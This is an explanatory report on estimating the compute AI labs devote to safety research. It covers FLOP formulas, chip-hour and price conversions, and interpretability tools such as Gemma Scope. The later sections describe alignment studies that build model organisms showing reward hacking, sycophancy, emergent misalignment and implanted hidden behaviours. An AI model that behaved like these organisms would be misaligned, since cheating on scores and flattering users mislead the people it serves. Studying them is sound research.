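# Estimating how much compute AI labs give to safety research

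## What is safety research compute, and how is it measured?

Safety research compute is the computing power that an AI company devotes to research meant to make its AI systems safer. Compute is the calculation that AI chips do, measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money. The companies that develop the most capable models are called labs. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and a few others. Outsiders have mostly tried to count the compute used for alignment research, which looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

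Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders have to estimate the safety portion from public information. They care about it because AI research is largely experimental. As Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli borrows a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling compute without changing the staff speeds progress by about 37%. However, the exponents describe progress in AI software generally and may well differ for safety research.

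Compute is also easier to check than effort or good intentions. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, covering the same announcement in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports the company's caution that safety research's share of compute does not directly measure the total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. For example, ten people reading transcripts of a model's behaviour may be doing valuable safety work while using almost no compute.

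### Where a lab's compute goes

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces the model that a developer releases. The developer passes a very large body of text through a network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the text well. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of these runs with what three companies spent on research compute, meaning all the compute used to develop models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. Over roughly a year, they accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data,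 testing ideas, and models that the companies never released.

Research compute does not include the compute used to serve customers. Running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for labs to publish how they use their chips, separates serving customers from several other uses. One is running safeguard classifiers, which are models that check another model's inputs or outputs for misuse while it is running. Another is internal inference, the company's own use of its models, which includes coding agents that work for the staff, evaluations, and the practice answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning (training in which the developer rewards the better attempts). Dean and Larsen count spare chips, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in service as idle.

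Alignment and interpretability work falls mostly within research compute, but it is spread across different uses. Anthropic's *Alignment* team page lists methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, as well as tests of whether it stays that way. Comparing two such methods is an experiment. The better method may then become part of the final training run, and the later tests are internal inference. Anthropic describes its interpretability team's task as understanding how large language models work internally. To do this, the team may run an existing model over a large amount of text, record its internal activity, and train small networks on the recordings. Safeguard classifiers run alongside customers' conversations, and people disagree about whether to include them, or the safety-related part of a final training run, in the total.

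### Counting operations

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 0.3 by 1.7. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer must perform to train a model. Training compute is therefore measured in FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit for a chip's speed, because the abbreviations look alike.

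Outsiders cannot count the operations in someone else's training run, but they can get close with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The reasoning behind this estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations. *CWM* (2025) explains in its own derivation that the backward pass takes more because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs to each layer.

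OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is a convenient reference point because its developers published the calculation of its training compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, lists 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and the result by six, gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule leaves out the attention operation, which relates each token to the earlier ones. The GPT-3 paper omits it because attention usually accounts for less than 10% of the total compute in models of that kind. This reason doesn't hold for very long texts, because the compute attention uses per token grows with the length of the text. In a standard design, attention uses as much compute as everything else combined once the text's length in tokens is about twelve times the network's width.

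Many recent models also have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token, and with 17 trillion training tokens the rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would overstate the run's compute about thirtyfold.

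Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still applies the factor of six to ordinary training, but for reinforcement learning it adds up the compute used to generate the practice answers, run a second copy of the model for reference, and update the parameters. Running a model without training it needs only the forward pass, or about 2 × parameters × tokens. Much safety research does only this. For example, recording a model's internal activity over a billion tokens takes a third of the compute needed to train the model on them.

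### From operations to chip-hours and money

Labs buy and schedule chips by the hour, so an estimate in FLOP is more useful when converted to chip-hours. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 989 × 10¹² operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. Real jobs run below this peak because data has to travel between chips and some chips wait for others. The fraction of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation.

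At an assumed utilisation of 40%, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations would therefore take roughly 220,000 H100-hours, or about nine days on a thousand chips. This figure is a conversion, as *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that OpenAI took its measurements for GPT-3 on the older V100 chip.

The last step is to multiply by a price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October 2026, $2.74 in an index of completed rentals and a provisional median of $3.53 among advertised rates. They come from different data and are not interchangeable. The completed rentals are the better guide to what people pay, and at $2.74 an hour, GPT-3's training run would cost about $600,000.

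This figure depends on the assumed utilisation and price. Denain and Wu use the same formula but assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00. Their utilisation is low partly because they have in mind the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections.

| Assumptions for the GPT-3 run | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, $2.74 an hour | 220,000 | $600,000 |
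| 40% utilisation, $3.53 an hour | 220,000 | $780,000 |
| 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | 252,000 | $380,000 |
| 15% utilisation, $3.00 an hour | 588,000 | $1,760,000 |

The highest cost is more than four times the lowest, even though nobody disputes the run's size in FLOP. The spread is wider for reinforcement learning, because Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

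Dollar figures also need a date, because prices change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices amid a surge in demand in 2026. Long contracts can lower the price a lab pays. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, slightly below the market rate, reasoning that the company had multi-year discounts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon.

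Since labs own or rent many kinds of chip, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit precision, which represents numbers more coarsely but lets chips work faster. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's GB200 as about two and a half. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 × 10¹² operations a second, twice its 16-bit peak, so dividing the operations in a 16-bit training run by the 8-bit speed gives half the true number of hours.

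The conversion also works in reverse, from spending to a number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on cloud computing at the end of 2024. Dividing that by $1.95 an hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

Safety research consists largely of experiments, so its share of a lab's compute will probably look smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours or dollars. Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a lab spends the same amount on each, and utilisation is 35% in the final run and 15% in the experiments, the experiments account for half of the money but only 30% of the operations.

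### What a share is a share of

A percentage for safety research is ambiguous unless its numerator, denominator and period are specified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives all three for its 6% figure. The numerator is the compute used for what Anthropic counted as safety work, the denominator is Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and the period is 13 to 20 July 2026.

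Safety research's share of compute depends most obviously on the denominator. A lab might have 100 million H100-hours in a month, of which 50 million serve customers, 40 million go to research and 10 million are idle. If safety research takes 2 million, its share is 2% of all compute but 5% of research compute. "All compute" is also hard to define, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the labs' models for their own cloud customers. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding those chips can shift an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

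A third denominator is the compute a company has secured by a given date, which OpenAI used in its 2023 compute pledge. The amount promised is then fixed, so its share of the company's total falls as the company adds compute. If a lab promises a fifth of its current chips and its fleet then triples every year, the promised amount is about 7% of the fleet after one year and 2% after two. OpenAI's fleet grew at about that pace between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, judging by the power capacity it has disclosed.

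The period measured matters because labs use compute unevenly over time. Safety's share will be low in a week when a large training run occupies most of the chips, and it may be much higher the week after the run ends, even if the safety teams' work hasn't changed.

### Floors, ceilings and point estimates

An outsider can estimate a floor, or minimum, for a lab's safety compute by adding up the compute behind every safety paper it has published. If the sums are right, the lab used at least that much, and it may have used far more on work it did not publish. A ceiling, or maximum, is harder to estimate because it requires knowing what the rest of the compute was for. For example, if final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, then at most 90.4% went to safety experiments, but that ceiling is too high to be useful.

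A point estimate is a best guess, so a careful one comes with a range. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic is 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 145,000 to 298,000. This means Epoch AI puts a one-in-ten chance on the true figure being outside that range.

An estimate can turn out to be a lower bound even if it wasn't intended as one. Denain and Wu recalculated the share of MiniMax's compute that went to final training runs, this time excluding its video models, and got a median of 12.2%. They removed the video models' training from the numerator but could not remove the research behind those models from the denominator. The result is therefore too low, and in a footnote they tell readers to treat it as a lower bound. Estimates of safety compute face the same difficulty whenever the numerator and denominator come from different sources.

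### The kinds of evidence

Published experiments are the most plentiful source, since any reader can apply the rule of six to a paper that gives the size of its models and the number of tokens. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) similarly estimated the FLOP behind 36 training innovations in capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more able. In interpretability, the largest identifiable use of compute is often training sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Alignment teams also train model organisms, which are models with a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden goal, and readers can estimate the compute for these in the same way. Compute pledges are companies' public promises to give safety work a stated amount or share of compute. Current and former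 employees have sometimes described what safety teams received in practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has provided a company's own measurement since September 2026.

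## How much compute do the largest published interpretability projects use?

The largest interpretability project with a published compute figure is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. It used roughly 46,000 H100-hours, worth about $125,000 at the October 2026 price of completed rentals. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, probably used two to three times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained wider individual autoencoders on their own models, but they keep those models' dimensions secret, so outsiders can only guess how much compute the training used. All of these projects consist mainly of sparse autoencoders or closely related models, and a short formula accounts for most of their compute.

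### What a sparse autoencoder costs to train

As a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list at the end of each layer has 3,584 numbers, and this length is called the activation width. A single number rarely means anything on its own, because the model mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

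Researchers first run the model over a large amount of text to collect its activations. Gemma 2 9B has about 9.2 billion parameters, so at two operations per parameter per token, a forward pass over 8 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 100 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

Researchers then usually store the activations on disk. At 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes, so 8 billion lists of 3,584 numbers fill about 115 terabytes for a single location in a single layer.

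The last step is to train the autoencoder, which consists mostly of two large matrices. The encoder multiplies the activations by one matrix to get a strength for every feature, and a threshold or similar rule sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder uses the other matrix to rebuild the original activations from the few features that remain. Training adjusts both matrices until the rebuilt list is close to the original. Each matrix has one entry for every pairing of an activation with a feature, which gives:

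autoencoder parameters ≈ 2 × activation width × number of features

The rule of six from ordinary language-model training then gives:

training FLOP ≈ 12 × activation width × number of features × tokens

One of DeepMind's standard autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B has 131,072 features and therefore about 940 million parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens took 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about 32 H100-hours, or less than $90.

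DeepMind also published a timing that can be used to test the formula. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that eight of Google's TPU v3 chips processed one batch for an autoencoder with 131,072 features in 45 milliseconds, at 50.8% utilisation. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the size used, the formula gives 2.31 × 10¹³ FLOP. Eight of these chips have a combined peak of about 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so at the reported utilisation they would perform 2.25 × 10¹³ FLOP in 45 milliseconds, which is less than 3% below the formula's result.

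In this example, collecting the activations takes more than three times as much compute as training the autoencoder. But one pass through the model can supply activations from every layer. DeepMind recorded activations at three locations in each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, so one pass could supply 126 sets. Running the model therefore uses most of the compute when a researcher trains one autoencoder, but training uses most of it when a lab trains hundreds.

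The compute needed to train an autoencoder rises in proportion to its number of features, and researchers tend to use more text for larger autoencoders. DeepMind's widest ones for Gemma 2 9B have 1,048,576 features and were trained on 16 billion tokens. Each has 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as Gemma 2 9B itself. Training each one took about 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 500 H100-hours, sixteen times as much as the standard autoencoder.

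The formula also works for transcoders. A transcoder has the same two matrices, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than rebuild that input (an MLP is the block of ordinary artificial neurons in each layer). This makes it more useful for tracing how one feature leads to another. An MLP's input and output have the same width, so the parameter count barely changes.

### Gemma Scope

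Gemma Scope covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with about 2.6 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders. DeepMind trained several versions of each, which differ in how many features are active at once, and released more than 2,000 versions in total. It trained each version on between 4 billion and 16 billion tokens.

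Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on about 8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the model and 6.6 × 10²² for Gemma Scope. The 15% leaves out the compute Google used to generate "distillation labels", the predictions of a larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. Including it would raise the model's total and so lower Gemma Scope's share.

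Both comparisons therefore come to roughly 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but DeepMind probably derived both comparisons from the same internal total, so they are not independent evidence for that total.

The paper's list of autoencoders provides a better check. Applying the formula to one version of each autoencoder listed gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The release has about five versions of each on average, which raises the total to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. By this estimate, the standard autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B account for half of the compute, and the six largest designs, with about a million features each, account for another 30%.

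The released autoencoders therefore account for nearly all of DeepMind's reported compute, so the figure can include little compute for failed runs or experiments to choose settings. DeepMind may have needed few of these, but it seems more likely that the figure omits most of them. In that case, 6.5 × 10²² FLOP is a good estimate for the released autoencoders but too low for the whole project.

At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s would supply this much compute in just under two days. DeepMind used its own TPUs, so the $125,000 is what the same work would cost on rented H100s, not what Google paid. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, it would cost about $160,000.

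### The cost of storing activations

DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk for Gemma Scope. Storing them may have cost more than the compute. Cloud companies' list prices for standard storage are around $20 per terabyte per month, so 20 pebibytes would cost $450,000 a month. At that rate, storage would cost more than the $125,000 of compute after just over a week.

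Google presumably pays much less than the list price for its own disks. At a tenth of that price, storage would have cost more than compute after almost three months. DeepMind did not publish how long it kept the data or what the disks cost, so either storage or compute could have cost more.

At list prices, storing one location's activations for a month costs about $2,300, while running Gemma 2 9B over the same text again costs about $280. Lieberum and colleagues instead calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the model once more to regenerate them, though they acknowledged that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. Cheap internal storage might explain much of the difference, as might lower utilisation when the model runs.

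Another reason they stored the data was to retrain autoencoders whenever they wanted and try several levels of sparsity without running the language model each time. They noted that generating activations on the fly would make more sense for a team that knew its settings in advance or had limited disk space.

The disks also had to be fast, because an autoencoder is so shallow that the chips get through data very quickly. Processing 4,096 lists of activations every 45 milliseconds requires reading about 1.3 gigabytes a second for a single training job. DeepMind built shared servers so that several jobs could use the same data after one read.

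An estimate of safety compute in FLOP or chip-hours leaves out all of this. The omission hardly matters for most AI experiments, but the estimate could miss more than half the cost of a project like Gemma Scope.

### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind released the successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It includes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reported about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), gives neither the total compute nor the number of training tokens.

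The amount of stored data suggests roughly how many tokens were used. Gemma 3's dimensions are public, and storing activations from every location that the autoencoders and transcoders need, in all five models, takes about 10 megabytes per token at 32-bit precision. At that rate, 110 petabytes would hold activations for about 11 billion tokens. This is in the same range as Gemma Scope, and McDougall and colleagues wrote that they largely kept the earlier training method, so 8 billion tokens per autoencoder is a reasonable assumption.

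The parameter count is harder to pin down because "over 1 trillion" is ambiguous. The autoencoders on every layer have just over 1 trillion parameters in total at a single level of sparsity. Including both levels and all versions of the transcoders on every layer raises the total to about 3.5 trillion. Multiplying this by six and by 8 billion tokens gives 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half of GPT-3's training compute. That would take about 120,000 H100-hours and cost about $320,000.

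This estimate is much less certain than the one for Gemma Scope. If DeepMind used only 4 billion tokens per tool, the true figure would be half as large. But the estimate leaves out several groups of tools, including extra autoencoders on selected layers and versions that DeepMind adapted to chat models. At the list price used above, storing 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million a month, about seven times the estimated cost of the compute.

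### Tools that span several layers

Gemma Scope 2 also includes tools that work on several layers at once, because a model may spread a single feature over more than one layer. A cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature needs a separate set of decoder weights for every layer it writes to, which on average is about half the layers in the model:

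cross-layer transcoder parameters ≈ activation width × number of features × (1 + layers ÷ 2)

The number of features here is the total across all layers. If researchers keep the number of features per layer fixed, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples both the parameters and the compute. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. They reduced the compute needed by skipping calculations for inactive features, which made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and by starting from autoencoders they had already trained.

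Anthropic, whose researchers had developed the method, published estimates in 2025 of what it would cost on Gemma 2:

| Model | Features | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The parameter formula and the rule of six reproduce both FLOP figures to within about 3%. A single cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would therefore take about a tenth as much compute as all of Gemma Scope, and cost roughly $10,500. Anthropic's researchers argued that the method still gives at least as much performance for its compute as a separate transcoder for each layer, because it needs far fewer features in total to perform equally well. They also noted that skipping inactive features, which they had not done, could cut the compute considerably.

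These estimates are for Google's open models. Anthropic reported that the largest run for its own Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 16 billion tokens. The formula also requires the model's activation width and number of layers, which Anthropic has not published.

### When the model is secret

Most of what labs want to understand is inside their own commercial models, so the same problem affects the best-known interpretability work of 2024. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the training formula needs the activation width, the number of features and the number of tokens:

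| Model studied | Activation width | Features in largest autoencoder | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1 million | 16 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-4 | Secret | 16 million | 40 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ × width |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Secret | 34 million | Not published | Unknown |

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the GPT-4 autoencoder. GPT-4's width is the only unknown in the formula for training compute, so an outsider can estimate the compute by assuming a plausible width. If GPT-4 were as wide as GPT-3 (12,288), training the autoencoder would take 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 66,000 H100-hours, which is more than all of Gemma Scope used. If GPT-4 were twice as wide as GPT-3, the compute would double.

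However, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote code that skips most of the work for inactive features. The encoder still has to calculate a strength for every feature to find the strongest ones, but this is only a sixth of the operations in the formula. Almost all of the rest involves features that are inactive for a given token, so skipping them could cut the compute by up to a factor of six, to about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP or 11,000 H100-hours. The researchers found that the encoder's calculation was much of the compute in practice, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower end of this range.

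Collecting the activations takes additional compute. The amount depends on GPT-4's number of parameters, which is also secret. For every 100 billion parameters the model uses per token, running it over 40 billion tokens takes 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The researchers took activations from five sixths of the way through the model, so they could have saved some compute by stopping there.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the ICLR version of OpenAI's paper, plots the compute for a series of autoencoders, but only as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The marks on the axis run from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. Converting them to FLOP requires the total for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

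The paper also reports that when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This 10% measures how much information the autoencoder preserved, not how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

Gao and colleagues also wrote that "compute constraints" had prevented them from training the largest autoencoder until it stopped improving. For GPT-4, they found that the number of tokens needed to reach that point grows roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Since the compute per token also grows with the number of features, doubling the features takes about three times the compute. The remark shows that the team had a compute limit, but not how large it was.

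Even less is public about Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. They chose the number of training steps for the largest autoencoder by measuring how the results of smaller runs improved with compute. They withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competition.

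An outsider would have to guess the model's width and the number of training tokens. If the width were 8,192, the largest autoencoder would have about 550 billion parameters, and each billion tokens of training would take 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training would take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in total if Anthropic used 4 billion tokens, like the smallest runs in Gemma Scope, and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP if it used 40 billion, as OpenAI did. Both totals are plausible, so the paper is of little use for estimating how much compute Anthropic gave to interpretability.

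The number of features is also a poor measure of how useful the result was. In Anthropic's largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they did not respond to anything in a sample of 10 million tokens. Anthropic used compute to train all 34 million features, but only about 12 million worked. Gao and colleagues changed the training method and reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their own largest autoencoder.

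### Small projects and hidden overheads

Most published work on autoencoders is far smaller than this. *Aligned Training* (2026) trained each autoencoder on 50 million tokens, which took about 13 minutes on one H100. At $2.74 an hour, that costs about 60 cents. Some company releases use relatively little text too. Qwen-Scope, a 2026 release with 14 sets of autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, used half a billion tokens from the models' training data, according to Alibaba Cloud. Training an autoencoder of a given size on half a billion tokens takes a sixteenth as much compute as training it on 8 billion.

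Small projects are still useful for estimating large ones because their authors often publish the chip-hours they used, which can be much higher than a calculation from FLOP would suggest. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduces software for training cross-layer transcoders. Its example for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer and 307 million tokens, ran on eight H100s for 17 hours and 35 minutes, or 141 H100-hours. The formula gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take only 25 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If the reported time covers only training, the chips ran at about 7% of their peak speed.

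DeepMind's 50.8% shows that an experienced team can do much better. Gao and colleagues found that a simple implementation of their largest autoencoders could be ten times slower than their optimised one. Outsiders seldom know how well a lab has optimised its research code, so an estimate in chip-hours is less reliable than the FLOP estimate it is based on.

The finished tools may also account for only a small part of a project's compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has an unusually complete list, measured in hours on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory:

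| Work | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| Runs and tests of settings on one layer of Gemma 3 4B | 300 |
| Five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B | 140 |
| Tests of settings for another type of transcoder | 225–350 |
| Evaluation | About 230 |

Most single-layer runs took about three hours, but the whole project took between 900 and 1,000 hours. The five transcoders that cover the full model account for about 15% of that total, so an estimate based on them alone would be too low by a factor of six or seven. The total also excludes the compute for 50,000 to 80,000 requests to Claude, which the researchers used as a judge in one evaluation.

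However, multiplying the Gemma Scope figure by six would probably give too high an estimate. When a single run takes a lot of compute, researchers have a strong reason to choose settings using smaller runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this for their largest autoencoders, testing learning rates at small scale and extrapolating the trend.

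## How much compute do model organisms and other alignment experiments use?

Many published alignment experiments start from a finished model and train it only briefly, so they use little compute. Training a small model organism can take a few minutes on one H100 and cost less than a dollar. Studies that train models from scratch use far more, about 15,000 to 20,000 H100-hours for each 7-billion-parameter model. Compute is hardest to estimate for experiments on Claude and other commercial models whose sizes are secret. A single reinforcement learning run on one of them could plausibly take anywhere from 30 to 20,000 H100-hours.

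### Rebuilding an experiment's compute

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, follows the same rule of six as any other training. Fine-tuning every parameter of an open model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 30 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which costs about $80. The token count includes repeats, so ten passes over 10 million tokens count as 100 million.

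A full experiment usually takes more than one training run, because researchers compare several variants and repeat each with different random seeds (numbers that set the order of the data and other random choices) to check that a difference isn't luck. They often have another model write the training data, and they test every trained model on many prompts. Both steps take about 2 floating-point operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes.

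The table extends the example to three variants with five seeds each. It assumes that a second 70-billion-parameter model generates the data and that each of the 15 trained models generates 10 million tokens of test answers.

| Part of the experiment | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the training data | 100 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 39 |
| Training 15 models | 1.5 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 442 |
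| Testing 15 models | 150 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 59 |

The chip-hours for generating text assume 10% utilisation, because a model generates one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. The whole experiment takes about 540 H100-hours and costs about $1,500, roughly eighteen times as much as a single run.

Comparisons across dataset sizes add up in the same way. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) found that a model learns more from alignment training if it is first trained on documents about how it should behave. This held at every fine-tuning dataset size tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000. If the researchers doubled the size at each step, trained with and without the documents, and used four seeds throughout, as in the main comparison, the fine-tuning took sixteen times as much compute as the largest single run. At 1,000 tokens per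 example, that is about 53 H100-hours for a model with 10 billion parameters.

Many researchers reduce the compute with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training still involves running every token forwards through the model and passing the error backwards, but it skips calculating updates for the original parameters. This removes about a third of the operations, so the factor of six becomes roughly four. LoRA also uses much less memory, so researchers can use fewer chips.

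### Small model organisms

Much recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies three model organisms with this problem, trained on medicine, finance and sports. On prompts outside those subjects, 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned.

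*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) includes a model organism for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, on 605 examples of reward hacking and an equal number of harmless ones. Its reward-hacking score rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. If each example had 1,000 tokens and the researchers made three passes through the data, the training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That would take about nine minutes on one H100 and cost about 40 cents.

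Testing a model organism can take nearly as long as the training run above. The emergent misalignment study collected eight answers to each of 168 prompts, or 1,344 answers per organism. If a 14-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens per answer, generating them all takes less than a fifth of the operations used in that training run, but about six minutes of chip time at 10% utilisation.

Africa and Mani (2026) built model organisms in several sizes for *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* and found that training a model to answer consistently can strengthen bad tendencies it already has. One sycophantic organism, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily, needed only about 20 training examples and ten passes over them. On a 20-billion-parameter model, this training would take about 40 seconds of H100 time.

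Africa and Mani used five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one for the 70-billion-parameter models, citing compute constraints. Training a reward-hacking organism of that size would take only about two H100-hours, or $5, assuming about 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and ten passes. But the model's parameters alone fill 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, more than one H100 can hold, and the researchers trained on one or two examples at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. They also had to put each organism through consistency training and testing. A small team may therefore run short of compute even when the estimated cost of training is trivial.

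Benchmarks made of model organisms can take more compute. AuditBench, which Anthropic lists among its alignment papers, is a 2026 set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. If each model took as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter example, the set would take about 1,650 H100-hours and cost $4,500.

### Reinforcement learning

For each generated token, reinforcement learning adds two forward passes to the usual six operations per parameter, one to write the token and one for a reference copy of the model to read it:

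reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ 10 × parameters × generated tokens

Ten is a rough figure, since some methods omit the reference copy and others train the model on the same answer several times. Utilisation is also lower, at 5% to 20% in Denain and Wu's main estimate.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a small example. The researchers trained a model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could earn reward only by cheating. They had first trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would stop the cheating from spreading into broader misalignment, but it did not.

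Each reinforcement learning run had 24 training steps with four problems per step. If the model made 16 attempts at each problem and wrote 4,000 tokens per attempt, it generated about 6 million tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a run would take between 5 and 6 H100-hours at 10% utilisation. Full fine-tuning on the documents would take about 8 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. Each condition had four or five reinforcement learning runs, so reinforcement learning probably used more chip time in total than training on the documents.

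### Experiments on Claude

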